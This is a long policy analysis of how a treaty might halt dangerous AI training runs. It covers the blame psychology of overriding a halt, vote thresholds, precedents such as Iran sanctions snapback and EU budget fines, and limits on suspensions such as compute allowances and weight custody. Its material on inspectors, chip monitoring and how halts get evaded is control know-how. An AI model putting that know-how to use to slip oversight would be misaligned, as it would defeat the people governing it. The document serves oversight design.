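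The difference between acting and failing to act also matters. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while his opponent orders it. The opponent gets a stomach ache either way. 65% of the students rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, the figure was 68%. Most students who made the distinction in the tennis story said John did more to cause the harm when he spoke.

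A later experiment in the same paper is closer to the council's problem. In it, 48 people rated treating or not treating an infection, where one option carried a 20% risk of brain damage and the other 15%. When they took the role of a public health official, they rated doing nothing 23 points higher than treatment on a scale from −100 to 100, averaged across cases where treatment was riskier and cases where doing nothing was. But people preferred doing nothing in only 13% of the comparisons where it was riskier, so they were leaning toward inaction rather than refusing to act.

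*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, by Jamison, Yay and Feldman, repeated one of the 1991 experiments in 2020 with 313 people and a preregistered plan. According to the entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* in FORRT's catalogue of replications, participants again judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, by at least 0.45 standard deviations.

A halt rule's default determines which choice counts as an omission. If a halt continues until the council lifts it, releasing a dangerous run is an act and keeping a safe one stopped is an omission. If the halt lapses unless the council confirms it, members can release a dangerous run by doing nothing, and people will probably judge them less severely for it. Blame is therefore a reason, in addition to arithmetic, why a drafter who worries more about dangerous releases than about needless halts should make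 the halt continue by default.

### Overriding a machine's advice

The closest evidence on people who set aside an automated recommendation comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

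Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with Americans in 2023. They also extended it to German adults and German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts while American courts use juries. The average ratings were as follows.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
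|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups judged the doctor who rejected standard advice most harshly. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting that advice was 0.71 points in the replication, down from 1.90 in the 2021 paper. The replication confirms the direction of the effect but suggests that the 2021 estimate of its size is unreliable. When the advice was unusual, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting it.

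The penalty for an override thus seems to depend on whether the machine's advice matches accepted practice. A council that overrides a test that most experts use and trust would look reckless if the run then did harm. If experts regard the test as eccentric, members could release the run at much less risk to their reputations. Wide agreement on the test therefore makes the halt harder to override, even if the voting rule stays the same.

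Doctors expect blame whether they follow an AI system or override it. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the doctor would still be at fault. Others worried about their legal position if their judgment differed from the system's. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), doctors can be liable for negligently following a flawed recommendation, and if AI becomes part of standard care, they may also be liable for ignoring a good one.

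### Why councils and states may behave differently

In all of these experiments, individuals judged other individuals and knew exactly who had decided what. Voters rarely know that much about an international council. The Zurich players could also spend one point to punish anyone they chose, whereas a government must punish another by imposing sanctions, withholding cooperation or leaving the treaty, all of which may hurt it too. Nobody in the experiments lobbied the decision makers or offered them a job afterward.

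Council members would also face several audiences. A delegate who votes to release her own country's leading developer might be praised at home and condemned everywhere else. If her government ordered the vote, it is unclear whether people would blame her, the government or the council. Bartling and Fischbacher cite Roland Vaubel's argument that governments use the International Monetary Fund as a scapegoat for harsh loan conditions that they want but would rather not defend. This suggests that states shift blame much as people do, but it is an interpretation of government behavior, not an experimental result. The laboratory evidence can help a drafter guess which way a design will push members, but it can't show how strongly.

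### Design choices that move blame

Whatever majority an override requires, the clause must say whether each member's vote will be published. If a council votes ten to five in secret, all 15 members can later claim to have voted for the side that proved right. But secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to bribe or threaten members, because the developer cannot check how they voted. Secrecy achieves little on a very small council. If MIRI's two founding members approved something by consensus, everyone would know how both had voted.

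Recording override votes by name can also lead decision-makers to bypass a rule less openly. In every recorded vote, the Senate refused to suspend the deficit rules, but Congress evaded the same limits by less visible means. Other pressures may explain part of that contrast, but if a halt rule requires override votes to be recorded by name, it should require the same for votes to change the test or raise its threshold.

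The clause must also give the decision to one official or to a committee. A single official cannot share the blame, which encourages care but may make her too timid to correct false alarms. Lobbyists also have only one person to pressure. A committee is harder to intimidate, but its members can shift blame to each other. One compromise is to have a named official sign the technical case for release before the committee votes on it. OpenAI's September 2026 procedure is similar in that the leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case, but they also want the run to go ahead.

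Members who vote for an override should announce it themselves. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, found that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, people punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced it. They attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. A better messenger might therefore draw less punishment, but sending one is not a reliable way to escape blame.

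If the council that can override the halt also wrote the trigger, every override is an admission that its test was wrong, at least in that case, and members may defend a bad test out of pride. A separate body would have no such stake, but the separation gives each side an excuse. In the Zurich experiment, most of the punishment fell on whoever decided last. If the same is true of institutions, the people who wrote the trigger can make it far too sensitive and leave the other body to deal with the false alarms. That body can then cite the false alarms to excuse a bad release. Turnover can have a similar effect within one council, because new members can blame their predecessors for the trigger. A public log of false alarms and missed dangers, with the names of the people who set the threshold, would make both excuses harder to use.

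A refusal to override may leave no record, because the chair can keep the request off the agenda. A clause can prevent this by requiring a named vote within, say, 14 days of every halt. The record should list everyone who voted against, abstained or stayed away, since all three have the same effect when an override needs ten votes.

The record also needs a later entry on whether the danger was real, or it will list refusals without showing which were mistakes. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so the technical body could keep the last copy from a halted run and test it further under tight security. The results may be ambiguous, as those of Anthropic's biological tests were, but they would give outsiders better evidence than the conflicting claims of the developer and the council.

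### Whether more blame makes officials defensive

More exposure could simply lead council members to protect themselves. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports on a study in which Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials data on public service performance. This made the officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the results were poor. If a council's record has the same effect, members will be blamed for bad decisions but get no credit for good ones, so they will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

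The reply is that recording only overrides causes much of this problem, because a member can then avoid all exposure to blame by never voting for one. If the record also names members who refuse an override, either choice can bring blame, and members have more reason to follow the evidence. Hood also argues that blame has some value because it can help establish who was responsible.

Recording both choices would make the pressure on members more even, but not equal, because a disaster attracts more attention than a delayed product. It shouldn't be equal anyway, since members ought to fear a dangerous release about 20 times as much as a halt if it does 20 times as much harm. A more serious problem is that developers could use a list of refusals to see exactly whom to lobby, which could lead to more bad releases if the council already leans toward industry.

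A drafter can reduce that risk by requiring that the names of members who approve an override be published at once, and the names of members who refuse one be published when the follow-up tests are finished, or after a year at the latest. Overcautious members would still know that their votes will become public. A member who had kept a dangerous run stopped would have evidence that she was right when her name was published.

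## Choosing the vote needed to override a halt

Publishing votes shows who supported an override, but only some votes change the result. Suppose the 15 council members stand in a line, ordered from most to least keen to release a halted run. If lifting the halt takes ten votes, the tenth person in line is the *pivotal member*, whose vote settles the outcome. If she favors release, so do the nine in front of her, and the run resumes; otherwise it stays stopped.

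If the halt instead lapses unless ten members vote to keep it, six members can end it, so the pivotal member is the sixth, counting from the least cautious. With a simple majority of eight, the eighth member decides under either default, as long as everyone votes. Each additional vote required moves the pivotal position one place, toward the most cautious member if the halt continues by default and toward the least cautious if it lapses. A drafter should settle the default before choosing the number, because requiring more votes weakens a halt that lapses by default.

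### How many votes to require

Suppose the halt continues by default and each of the council's 15 members independently favors an override with probability 0.6. The chance that at least *k* members favor it is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to 15, of C(15, *j*) × 0.6^*j* × 0.4^(15 − *j*), where C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members. But council members have allies, so suppose instead that they vote in three blocs of five, and each bloc independently favors the override with probability 0.6. The chance that at least two blocs favor it is then 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%, and the chance that all three do is 0.6³, or about 22%.

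| Votes required | Chance of override, independent members | Chance of override, three blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79% | 65% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 11 | 22% | 22% |
| 12 | 9% | 22% |

Raising the requirement from eight votes to ten halves the chance of an override if members vote independently, but has no effect if they vote in blocs of five, because any two blocs have ten votes. Requiring eleven votes would prevent two blocs from overriding a halt on their own. A supermajority protects a halt only if it exceeds the number of votes a likely coalition can reach, which depends on the council's politics. If the blocs instead had seven, five and three members, the two largest could meet even a 12-vote requirement.

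But most halts may be false alarms, so making overrides rare is not the goal. In the earlier hypothetical, a trigger fires 100 times, 80 of them falsely. Assume again that releasing a dangerous run does 20 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, and suppose each member favors release with probability 0.8 when the run is safe and 0.4 when it is dangerous. Harm in the table is in units of one needless stop.

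| Votes required | Dangerous runs released (of 20) | Safe runs kept stopped (of 80) | Total harm, independent members | Total harm, three blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 86 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 18 | 149 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 13.1 | 17 | 65 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 28.1 | 29 | 65 |
| No override | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The second and third columns are for independent members. For them, a threshold of ten or eleven votes works best, and an override by simple majority is slightly worse than no override. The council does worse at every threshold when its members vote in blocs, because it then has three opinions instead of fifteen. With blocs, an override that needs eight or ten votes does almost twice as much harm as having no override.

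These results depend on how well members can recognize danger, which the clause's drafters won't know. If each member favored a dangerous run with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, eight votes would be the best of the four choices for an independent council. The case for a high vote threshold is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous or members have reasons to ignore it.

### Iran sanctions and the reversed default

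The United Nations Security Council also has 15 members. It normally needs nine votes to act, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a decision. In 2015 the Council agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear program. The powers negotiating the deal worried about relying on normal procedure if Iran broke its commitments, so they included a way to restore sanctions, known as snapback, that "cannot be blocked," according to an interview in Just Security.

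The text of Resolution 2231, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the steps:

- A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a serious breach.
- The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
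- If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.
- If the country that complained reports before then that the problem is resolved, the relief continues.

*UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) describes this as a reverse veto. A permanent member can usually block sanctions by voting no, but here a no vote on continuing the relief brings sanctions back. The deciding vote belongs to whichever permanent member is least willing to continue the relief.

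Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. Four votes followed over the next 13 months.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| September 26, 2025 | Extend the 2015 resolution by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| June 2026 | Hold a meeting about the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
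| September 17, 2026 | Extend the mandate of the expert panel monitoring the sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

Mishra (2025) reports that the first proposal needed nine votes. It got only four, so it would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China wrote the second proposal, which the same four members supported, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Because neither proposal passed, the sanctions returned automatically on September 27.

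Russia, China and Iran deny that this happened. They argue that the three European countries skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which goes through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board before anyone can go to the Council. They also argue that the Europeans had broken their own promises and lost the right to complain. On this view, the 2015 resolution expired on October 18, 2025, and the sanctions ended with it. Russia voted in the first round but stressed that taking part did not mean recognizing the procedure (Security Council Report, 2025).

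Sedehi points out that the Europeans had once used the same argument about skipped steps against Iran. They started the dispute procedure in 2020, but the joint commission never met. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records Britain's reply that the resolution requires only a notification. The resolution's paragraph on snapback supports Britain, but the deal attached to the resolution contains the longer procedure, and the resolution doesn't make clear which controls. An AI treaty that puts its trigger in the main text and its testing procedure in an annex could have the same problem. A government could then accept the halt rule in principle but insist that the test that triggered it did not count.

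The dispute matters because the sanctions returned by default but much of their enforcement did not. The committee that oversees them decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from naming a violator or even setting an agenda. The expert panel needs an ordinary resolution to continue, which is why the 2026 veto succeeded. Both votes in 2026 were 11 to 2, but procedural decisions such as holding a meeting cannot be vetoed, as the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* shows. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Council had never approved the panel's proposed members anyway. The sanctions still give willing governments a legal basis to act, but the Council has lost its main source of independent reporting on violations.

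The inspectors' mandate, budget and access to computing sites should therefore continue by default for as long as an AI halt lasts. Otherwise, a member that cannot get ten votes for an override can block the renewal of the inspectors' mandate instead.

The same resolution also used a reversed default to make some nuclear trade easier. Proposals that the deal's joint commission recommended went ahead unless the Council rejected them within five working days. Any permanent member could veto the rejection, so a single permanent member that wanted a sale could protect it from the other 14 Council members. A drafter who copies the snapback rule should check every other deadline in the text for a default that works against its purpose.

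An automatic AI halt would have one advantage over snapback, because a test result would start it, whereas snapback started with one country's belief that Iran was in breach. That discretion had already caused trouble in 2020, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. In its letter to the Council, published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution gave it a permanent right to do so because the text names it as a participant. Britain, France and Germany replied that the move would be "incapable of legal effect," according to Crisis Group, and most of the Council ignored it. A halt treaty should say which powers a member loses when it leaves.

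### Reverse voting on European budget fines

The European Union tried to toughen its budget rules by changing the default for fines. Under the old rules, a fine on a euro country for failing to correct an excessive deficit needed the support of a qualified majority of national ministers. Since December 2011, a fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, has taken effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact* sets the fine at 0.2% of the country's annual output. A qualified majority means at least 55% of the voting states, representing at least 65% of their combined population, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure*. A minority large enough to block a fine under the old rules could therefore keep one in place under the new rules.

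No country has paid a fine for missing its deficit target. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, used official documents, news reports and 22 interviews with officials to find out why. In each of three cases, the Commission avoided a fine before ministers had to vote on one.

Belgium clearly missed its 2012 deadline, and ministers confirmed this in 2013. The Commission should then have recommended either imposing a fine or canceling it, but it did neither because its lawyers doubted that a rule from late 2011 could apply to deficits from 2010 and 2011. For France in 2015, one measure showed compliance and another showed a shortfall of 0.2% of output. The Commission decided it could not conclude that France had failed, and gave it two more years. Spain and Portugal had clearly failed by 2016, so the Commission had to make a recommendation. It recommended canceling both fines, even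 though ministers could have blocked the fines only with a large majority (Gros, 2016, *The second death of the Stability Pact*).

The reverse vote made it harder for ministers to block a fine but left the Commission free not to propose one. Officials told Sacher that fining countries just emerging from a crisis would have been economically harmful and hard to explain to the public. They also valued the governments' willingness to cooperate. The voting rule may not have been the only obstacle to fines, since the commissioner in charge saw a broad European consensus for canceling the 2016 fines, and ministers might have had enough votes to reject them.

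In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that it had refrained from proposing fines despite the reverse vote. To remedy this, it proposed smaller fines that increase more gradually. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *How does the EU ensure that its member states keep their budgets*, 12 of the 27 member states still exceeded the 3% deficit limit in 2025. The Commission should not necessarily have fined all of them, because the rules contain escape clauses and let countries reduce their deficits over several years.

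Officials may be less reluctant to enforce a halt than a fine, because a fine adds to the troubles of a country already short of money, whereas a halt reduces the danger it responds to. But an AI council could easily repeat the mistake in the EU procedure by requiring a technical office to certify that a model failed its test before the halt begins. The office could then prevent the halt by declining to certify, without anyone having to get the 12 votes needed for an override. The halt should begin as soon as the laboratory records a result above the threshold, and anyone who thinks the result is wrong should have to get the votes to override the halt.

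### Waivers in world trade and the US Senate

The World Trade Organization (WTO) formally sets a higher threshold. Its founding agreement lets three fourths of the members waive a country's trade obligation in exceptional circumstances. The WTO had 166 members in 2025, so a waiver needs 125 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

In practice the members almost never vote on waivers. They agreed in 1995 to seek consensus first, meaning that no member present at the meeting formally objects. A waiver that nobody objects to therefore passes easily, even if few countries support it. For example, members have repeatedly extended waivers that give them time to update their tariff lists. A contested waiver is very hard to pass. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked for a waiver of intellectual property rules on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. More than 100 countries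 backed the idea, but several rich ones opposed it. The members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower decision, which covered only vaccine patents.

Countries avoid voting partly because each expects to be in the minority someday. Members of an AI council could do the same, since each knows its own developer could be halted next. A ten-vote rule would then require consensus in practice, so one objector could keep a safe run stopped. A dangerous run could also resume with only a few supporters if the other members preferred not to object openly. A compulsory named vote after every halt would prevent both outcomes, provided the council holds it even when everyone seems to agree.

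A US senator can object that a bill breaks the budget rules, and waiving many of those rules takes three fifths of all sitting senators, normally 60 votes. The requirement dates from the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985. It adds little protection against most bills, because the 60 votes they already need to end debate are usually enough to waive the rules too. It matters most for budget reconciliation bills, which the Senate can pass by simple majority.

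Republicans had 53 Senate seats in 2025 when they used a reconciliation bill to make expiring tax cuts permanent. Such a bill may not increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers, and waiving that limit takes 60 votes. Republicans avoided needing a waiver by measuring the bill against a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue, which made extending them appear to cost almost nothing. The Senate voted 53 to 47 to allow this. A simple majority could therefore avoid the 60-vote requirement by changing how deficits were measured, without changing the requirement itself.

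### Who takes the blame

When an override needs more votes, more members share the blame for a bad release and fewer can be blamed for a needless halt. For example, if a 15-member board requires 12 votes, at least 12 members are responsible for an override that goes wrong, while four are enough to keep a needless halt in place.

In the earlier blame calculation, the number of votes required changes members' incentives if they equally share *S*, the blame for leaving a halt in place, and *R*, the blame for releasing a dangerous run. If an override needs *k* votes, the *k* members who approve a bad release each take *R/k*. The smallest group that can block an override has 16 − *k* members, who each take *S*/(16 − *k*). A member who cares only about blame then favors release when the chance of danger is below (*S/R*) × *k*/(16 − *k*).

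Under an eight-vote rule, the highest chance of danger members will accept is *S/R*, the same as without sharing. This limit is about 1.7 times as high with ten votes and three times as high with twelve. If the blame for a bad release is 100 times that for a halt, members will accept a 1% chance of danger under an eight-vote rule and a 3% chance under a twelve-vote rule. If lobbying has cut that ratio to four, they will accept 25% and 75% respectively. Requiring more votes makes each one easier to get, so it may protect the halt less than the voting tables suggest.

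Blame rarely divides so neatly, and governments care about different audiences. After the September 2026 veto, the American delegate accused Russia and China of shielding their own dealings with Iran, while Iran thanked them. Being easy to identify deterred neither country. A small country with no developer of its own might find the same exposure much harder to bear, especially if its trade depends on the country whose run it is blocking.

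Reversing the default also changes who takes the blame. When EU ministers had to approve fines, the Commission could recommend one and leave the unpopular decision to them. Reverse voting made its recommendation close to final. One official told Sacher that a fine on Spain or Portugal would "simply have been impossible for people to understand." The ministers' role was still hard to judge from outside, and Transparency International EU objected in *Fudging the Eurozone budget rules* that they would settle the matter behind closed doors. An office whose finding can stop an AI company will face similar pressure, which is another reason to set its test procedure in advance.

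### When the votes are out of reach

A high vote threshold should make overrides less common, but it gives anyone who can't reach it a reason to look for another way around the rule. Senate Republicans changed the measurement, the Commission found France's results inconclusive, and Russia and China denied that the sanctions had returned. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop honoring the deal. A government facing a long halt on its leading developer could use all of these methods and could also withdraw from the treaty.

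The bar for an override should still not be low, because a low bar would release more runs openly. Instead, other ways of ending a halt should be at least as hard as the override. Declaring a recorded result invalid should require the same vote as changing the test. A halt already in force should continue to bind a member for a fixed period after the member gives notice of withdrawal, so that leaving doesn't release the run at once. No clause can physically stop a powerful state from ignoring a treaty, but a departure that everyone recognizes as a breach harms that state more than a disputed reading of an annex.

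The required vote should also be low enough that false alarms can realistically be corrected. In the example, a 12-vote rule leaves 28 safe runs stopped. Their developers would have a fair complaint, and their governments would have a good argument for weakening the test. Some drafters may prefer to start with a moderate requirement and raise it with each renewal.

### Vetoes, weighted votes, quorums and abstentions

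When every member has a veto, the outcome depends on the member most opposed to change. On a council of two, any threshold above one half requires both votes, so the default outcome stands whenever the members disagree. If each member independently favors release with probability 0.6, a halt ends 36% of the time when both must agree to lift it and 84% of the time when it lapses unless both confirm it. Scher and colleagues start with two members because a smaller group can change the agreement faster, though they expect others to join. A two-member council also makes it easier for the countries to trade votes, with each releasing the other's run. Requiring a favorable technical finding before either run can resume would make such a trade harder.

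Under weighted voting, a member's influence can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and an override needs 51. The largest member can win with either of the others, and those two cannot win together, so the member with one vote has exactly as much influence as the member with 49. Basing weights on computing capacity would create a further problem by giving the most votes to the countries with the most to gain from release. The EU's double test, which sets thresholds for both the number of states and their population, is one way to stop a few large members from passing a measure alone. The EU also requires a blocking minority to include a minimum number of states, so that a few large ones cannot block measures alone.

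A related question is whether members with a stake in the outcome should vote. The EU denies a vote to the country whose deficit is under review. The United Nations Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes under its chapter on peaceful settlement, as Verfassungsblog (2026) notes, but not from votes on enforcement measures under the next chapter. How members label a resolution can therefore determine who votes on it. An AI clause could exclude the country where the halted run is located, whatever the motion is called. Its drafters would then have to specify whether an override still needs eleven votes or a share of the remaining 14.

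A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, can make a strict voting rule very weak. If the quorum is eight members and an override needs two thirds of those present, six votes are enough to release a run. If abstentions don't count and five of the eight abstain, two votes are enough. Where a halt lapses unless the council confirms it, members who want the run released can end the halt by staying away, so that the council lacks the quorum to confirm it.

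The effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. In the Security Council, it makes the required nine votes harder to reach, so when South Korea put the September 2025 resolution to a vote and then abstained, it did not help the resolution pass. Under WTO consensus, silence helps a proposal pass. If a rule counts only votes for and against, an abstention lowers the number needed to win. A clause that requires "at least eleven of the council's 15 members" avoids all three problems, since anyone who abstains or stays away has not voted for release. It should also keep the threshold at eleven when a seat is vacant, or a government could make an override easier by delaying an appointment.

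## Setting the length and scope of a suspension

Once eleven members have voted for release, the council still has to decide what the release allows. An override without an end date lets the developer finish the run and keep the model. A suspension can allow much less, but only if it limits the scope of the work as well as the number of days.

Most experience with suspensions comes from budget rules, which about 120 economies had by the end of 2024, according to Eichengreen and Gupta's *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*. In *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, a 2020 note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Gbohoui and Medas recommend that an escape clause specify which events justify using it, who can activate it, how and when the rule returns, how to monitor the clause's use, and how to explain that use to the public. They prefer measurable events outside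 a government's control. By the same standard, a launch date that a developer promised to customers shouldn't justify a suspension, because the developer made that commitment itself.

Gbohoui and Medas mention in a footnote that limiting how far a suspension departs from the rule also helps. For AI, this limit probably matters most.

### What rigid rules cost in a crisis

The best argument for allowing suspensions is that a rule can do the most damage when conditions are already bad. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Andrian, Rodriguez and Valencia (2026) studied fiscal consolidations (spending cuts or tax increases meant to reduce a government's deficit) in about 100 countries between 1990 and 2022. When lenders were already demanding unusually high interest, a consolidation raised the chance of a recession by 7.9 percentage points in countries with strict budget rules and by 2.0 points in countries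 with weak ones. The damage lasted three to four years. In calm markets, the strictness of the rules made little difference.

They explain that strict rules force governments to cut spending immediately, when cuts hurt most. The added risk was 9.3 points under rules that limit the deficit, but statistically insignificant under rules that limit spending. A government controls its spending more directly than its deficit, which grows whenever a recession reduces tax revenue. Similarly, a developer controls how much computation it uses but not which abilities its model acquires. A halt triggered by an ability test is therefore more likely than one triggered by a computation limit to surprise the developer and to need a suspension.

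The study measures the harm done by rigid rules, not the benefit of escape clauses. Before 2008, only 8% of the consolidations happened in countries that had such a clause, and governments rarely used the ones they had. Some of the research that Eichengreen and Gupta review addresses escape clauses more directly, and it finds that budget rules restrain governments more when they include a well-specified escape clause, strict enforcement and a strong legal basis. These features tend to occur together, so the research can't show how much the escape clause contributes, but it does count against the idea that any escape clause weakens a rule.

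An AI halt could do similar harm. Suppose attackers are exploiting an unknown flaw in hospital software, and the model most likely to find the flaw is one whose training has just been halted because of its skill at cyberattacks. A council with no power to suspend the halt would have to leave the hospitals exposed or break the treaty. But to help the hospitals, the council would only need to let someone run the model on that one flaw, which is a much narrower permission than letting its training continue. The council should first check whether an older model could find the flaw.

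### When the clock starts

If a 60-day suspension starts on the day of the vote, the developer may lose the first week restarting its computers and installing safeguards, which gives it a reason to rush the safeguards or ask for more time. If the clock starts only when training resumes, the developer can hold the permission and use it months later, when the reason for it has gone. A clause can avoid both problems by starting the clock when the first computation begins, requiring the safeguards to be in place by then, and canceling the permission if the developer hasn't used it within 14 days.

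When the European Union relaxed its budget rules for defense spending, it set the same period, 2025 to 2028, for every country, regardless of when each was approved. Finance ministers approved the first 15 countries on July 8, 2025 (Tidey, 2025). Italy got its approval on November 9, 2026, with little more than two years left (Bonini, 2026).

A shared end date is easy to monitor, and nobody gains time by applying late. But it also gives every user a reason to seek an extension at the same time. Italy was the 19th of the EU's 27 members to join the suspension, and the users include four of the five most populous countries. If they all wanted more time in 2028, they would probably have enough votes among the ministers to get it. An AI council should give each run its own end date, so that developers and their governments have less reason to form a coalition.

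### Why time alone is a weak limit

The computation a developer can perform during a suspension is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the number of seconds. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 teraFLOP per second, or 990 trillion operations, at the precision developers commonly use for training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips of that power and achieves 40% of their top speed. It then performs

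100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

or about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. At that rate it passes the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours. In 30 days it reaches about 10^26, a hundred times the limit.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Computation in 30 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10^26 |
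| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 10^27 |

A one-day suspension for a developer with 100,000 chips permits more training than a 30-day suspension for one with 1,000. A time limit also gives developers a reason to add chips, since renting twice as many doubles the training they can do before the suspension ends. They can roughly double the speed again by using less precise arithmetic, if the model still trains well that way.

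The other weakness is that a model trained during the suspension still exists when the suspension ends. A trillion weights, the numbers that training produces, take up two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model also takes far less computing power than training it did. A halt on training does little about a model that already exists, so a halt that resumes on day 61 may come too late.

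A time limit is still useful because it forces the council to reconsider the suspension. The right length depends on when members expect new evidence. If a new test takes 20 days and the council needs ten more to study the results, 30 days makes sense. If the evidence will come from a six-month laboratory study, a 60-day suspension will expire before the council has anything new to discuss. In that case, the run should stay stopped while the study continues. Anthropic's biological tests were slow and ambiguous, so this situation may be common.

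### Limiting what the suspension releases

A *compute allowance* limits how much computation the developer may perform during a suspension, however many days it lasts. The suspension ends when the developer uses up the allowance or reaches the end date, whichever comes first. A developer with 100,000 chips could use an allowance of 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 84 minutes, or spread it over 30 days on about 195 chips. The model gets the same amount of training either way, so the council can allow a long suspension if it keeps the compute allowance small.

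For a run that has already used a great deal of computation, the allowance can be a share of that total. If a halt stops a run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an allowance of 10% permits another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The large cluster would use that in about a day and a half, and the technical body would then test the model again.

The allowance should cover every operation that trains or runs the model, including failed attempts and the production of practice data. Otherwise the developer could save its allowance for the final training and do the rest of the work without it being counted. The clause should also keep the training methods fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. With an improvement of that size in the middle of a suspension, a 10% allowance would achieve what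 previously required 72%. Their draft treaty has inspectors check that permitted mid-sized runs use only approved methods, and the same check would work here.

Measuring the compute allowance is practical if inspectors already know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access, while engineers develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips. Under a treaty without such monitoring, the developer would report its own usage, and compliance with the allowance would depend largely on its honesty.

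*Named runs only* means the permission applies to one run, identified by the saved copy of the model it starts from, its code, its data and its location. Without this limit, a developer could get permission for a modest medical model and use it for something more ambitious. Europe's defense clause has a similar restriction. Spain still has to follow the normal rules for all its other spending, according to The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats*.

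Even so, the defense clause covers more than new spending. It usually measures the increase from 2021, four years before the clause began (Heimberger, 2026, *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*). Poland had already raised its military spending from 1.6% of GDP in 2021 to 2.9% in 2024, so the early baseline also covers increases that governments had chosen without the clause. For an AI run, the baseline should be the moment of the halt.

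*No deployment* means that nobody may use the model during the suspension except for purposes the council has listed. The ban has to cover the developer's own staff as well as its customers, because staff could use a model that is good at programming to help design its successor, and they would still have that design after the halt resumed. In the hospital example, the listed purpose would be searching for the software flaw, and the compute allowance for further training could be zero.

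*Custody of the weights* gives the technical body partial control of the model. For example, the developer could keep the weights encrypted so that running the model requires one key from the developer and another from the technical body. Custody has to begin on the first day, because no one can be sure of finding copies the developer made earlier. But a custodian that holds the keys to several dangerous models is an attractive target for thieves, and the government that hosts it may be tempted to use the keys. Custody also cannot remove what the engineers learned during the run.

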